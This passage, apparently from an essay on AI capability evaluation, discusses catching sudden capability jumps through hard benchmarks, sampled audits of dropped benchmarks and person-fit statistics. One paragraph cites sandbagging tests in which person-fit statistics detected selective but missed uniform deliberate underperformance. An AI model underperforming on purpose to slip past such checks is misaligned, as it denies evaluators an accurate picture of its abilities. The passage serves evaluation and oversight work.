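The simplest safeguard is to include benchmarks that no current model can solve. They cost money to run and don't distinguish between existing models, but any success on them is immediately informative. A tester can make them mandatory and choose the rest of the suite by facility location or another rule.

Irregular follows this approach in FrontierCyber, which tests models on real software and hardware at several levels of difficulty.

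| Level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The Elite level still has room to reveal a future jump. A tester shouldn't rely on the difficulty labels alone, because both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones.

A hard benchmark also needs enough tasks. If a new model has a 5% chance of solving each of 20 independent tasks, it has a 64% chance of solving at least one. With 60 tasks, the chance is 95%. A single all-or-nothing test can go from zero to its maximum in one release, as Zero Energy did for OpenAI's models. The test then shows that capability has increased but can't measure any further increase.

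Hard benchmarks can quickly become easy. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty. The AI Security Institute spent five months building Zero Energy, and models solved it the first time the institute used it. Testers therefore need to start building the next hard benchmark before models solve the current one.

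Hard benchmarks can't cover every possible jump, because someone has to think of a skill before writing a test for it. They also don't protect against missing a jump on an ordinary benchmark that the tester dropped because its scores were predictable.

### Auditing the benchmarks that were dropped

Random audits of the dropped benchmarks address this gap. To detect a jump in a single skill, sampling items from every dropped benchmark works better than running a few in full.

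Suppose the tester has dropped 30 benchmarks of 500 items each, and a new model's score has jumped on one of them. As in the worked example, the model's predicted score on that benchmark is 53.5%, its true score is 85%, and predictions for past models have a typical error of 6.5 points. The tester sets the alarm threshold so that a model without a jump has about a 5% chance of triggering any false alarm across the 30 benchmarks.

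| Audit | Items run | Chance of detecting the jump |
|---|---|---|
| Three random benchmarks in full | 1,500 | 10% |
| 20 random items from each benchmark | 600 | 21% |
| 50 random items from each benchmark | 1,500 | 74% |
| 100 random items from each benchmark | 3,000 | 98% |

With the same 1,500 items, sampling every benchmark is about seven times as likely to detect the jump as running three random benchmarks in full. The full runs almost always miss the jump because they usually don't include the affected benchmark. If the jump affected six related benchmarks instead of one, three random full runs would include at least one of them about half the time.

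Sampling items from every benchmark has two drawbacks. The tester still has to set up all 30 benchmarks, so it saves less work than dropping some of them. The sample may also contain too few items that test the new skill to reveal a jump. If only 5% of a benchmark's items test that skill, a random sample of 50 will contain about two or three of them, and the total score will hardly change.

A tester who can't sample every benchmark for each release can instead run a few in full and rotate which ones. Running three per release covers all 30 in ten releases. This would eventually reveal a jump that later models share, but possibly several releases after the first model with the new skill came out. That delay may be unacceptable for dangerous capabilities, so it is safer to test those directly at every release.

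### Looking for unusual response patterns

The tester can also look for signs of a jump in the results already collected, for example with person-fit statistics. The best evidence for this method comes from the sandbagging tests in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, not from tests of jumps. In those sandbagging tests, person-fit statistics detected most cases of selective caution but missed most cases of uniform caution.

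A broad gain in capability is similar to a uniform change. The model's answers may look like those of any other strong model, in which case person-fit would often miss the gain. Comparing the model's estimated ability with its predecessor's would work better, as long as the suite has items hard enough to estimate both. A gain in one skill is more like selective caution, so person-fit might detect it, but only if the suite includes items that test that skill.

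The same idea applies to whole benchmarks. In the worked example, a tester who ran both benchmarks would have had a clear warning, because the second score was 4.8 typical errors above its prediction. If the two benchmarks had correlated at only 0.3, the predicted gain would have been 0.3 standard deviations, with a typical error of 0.95. The same gain of 3 standard deviations would have been only 2.8 typical errors above the prediction.

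The clearest sign of a capability jump is a divergence between scores on two strongly correlated benchmarks, but a compact suite drops one of them as redundant. Keeping two nearly identical benchmarks would help little, since a new skill would probably raise both scores. It is better to keep two that test different skills but have risen together in the past, such as mathematics and programming, so that the tester can notice when one score suddenly rises faster than the other.
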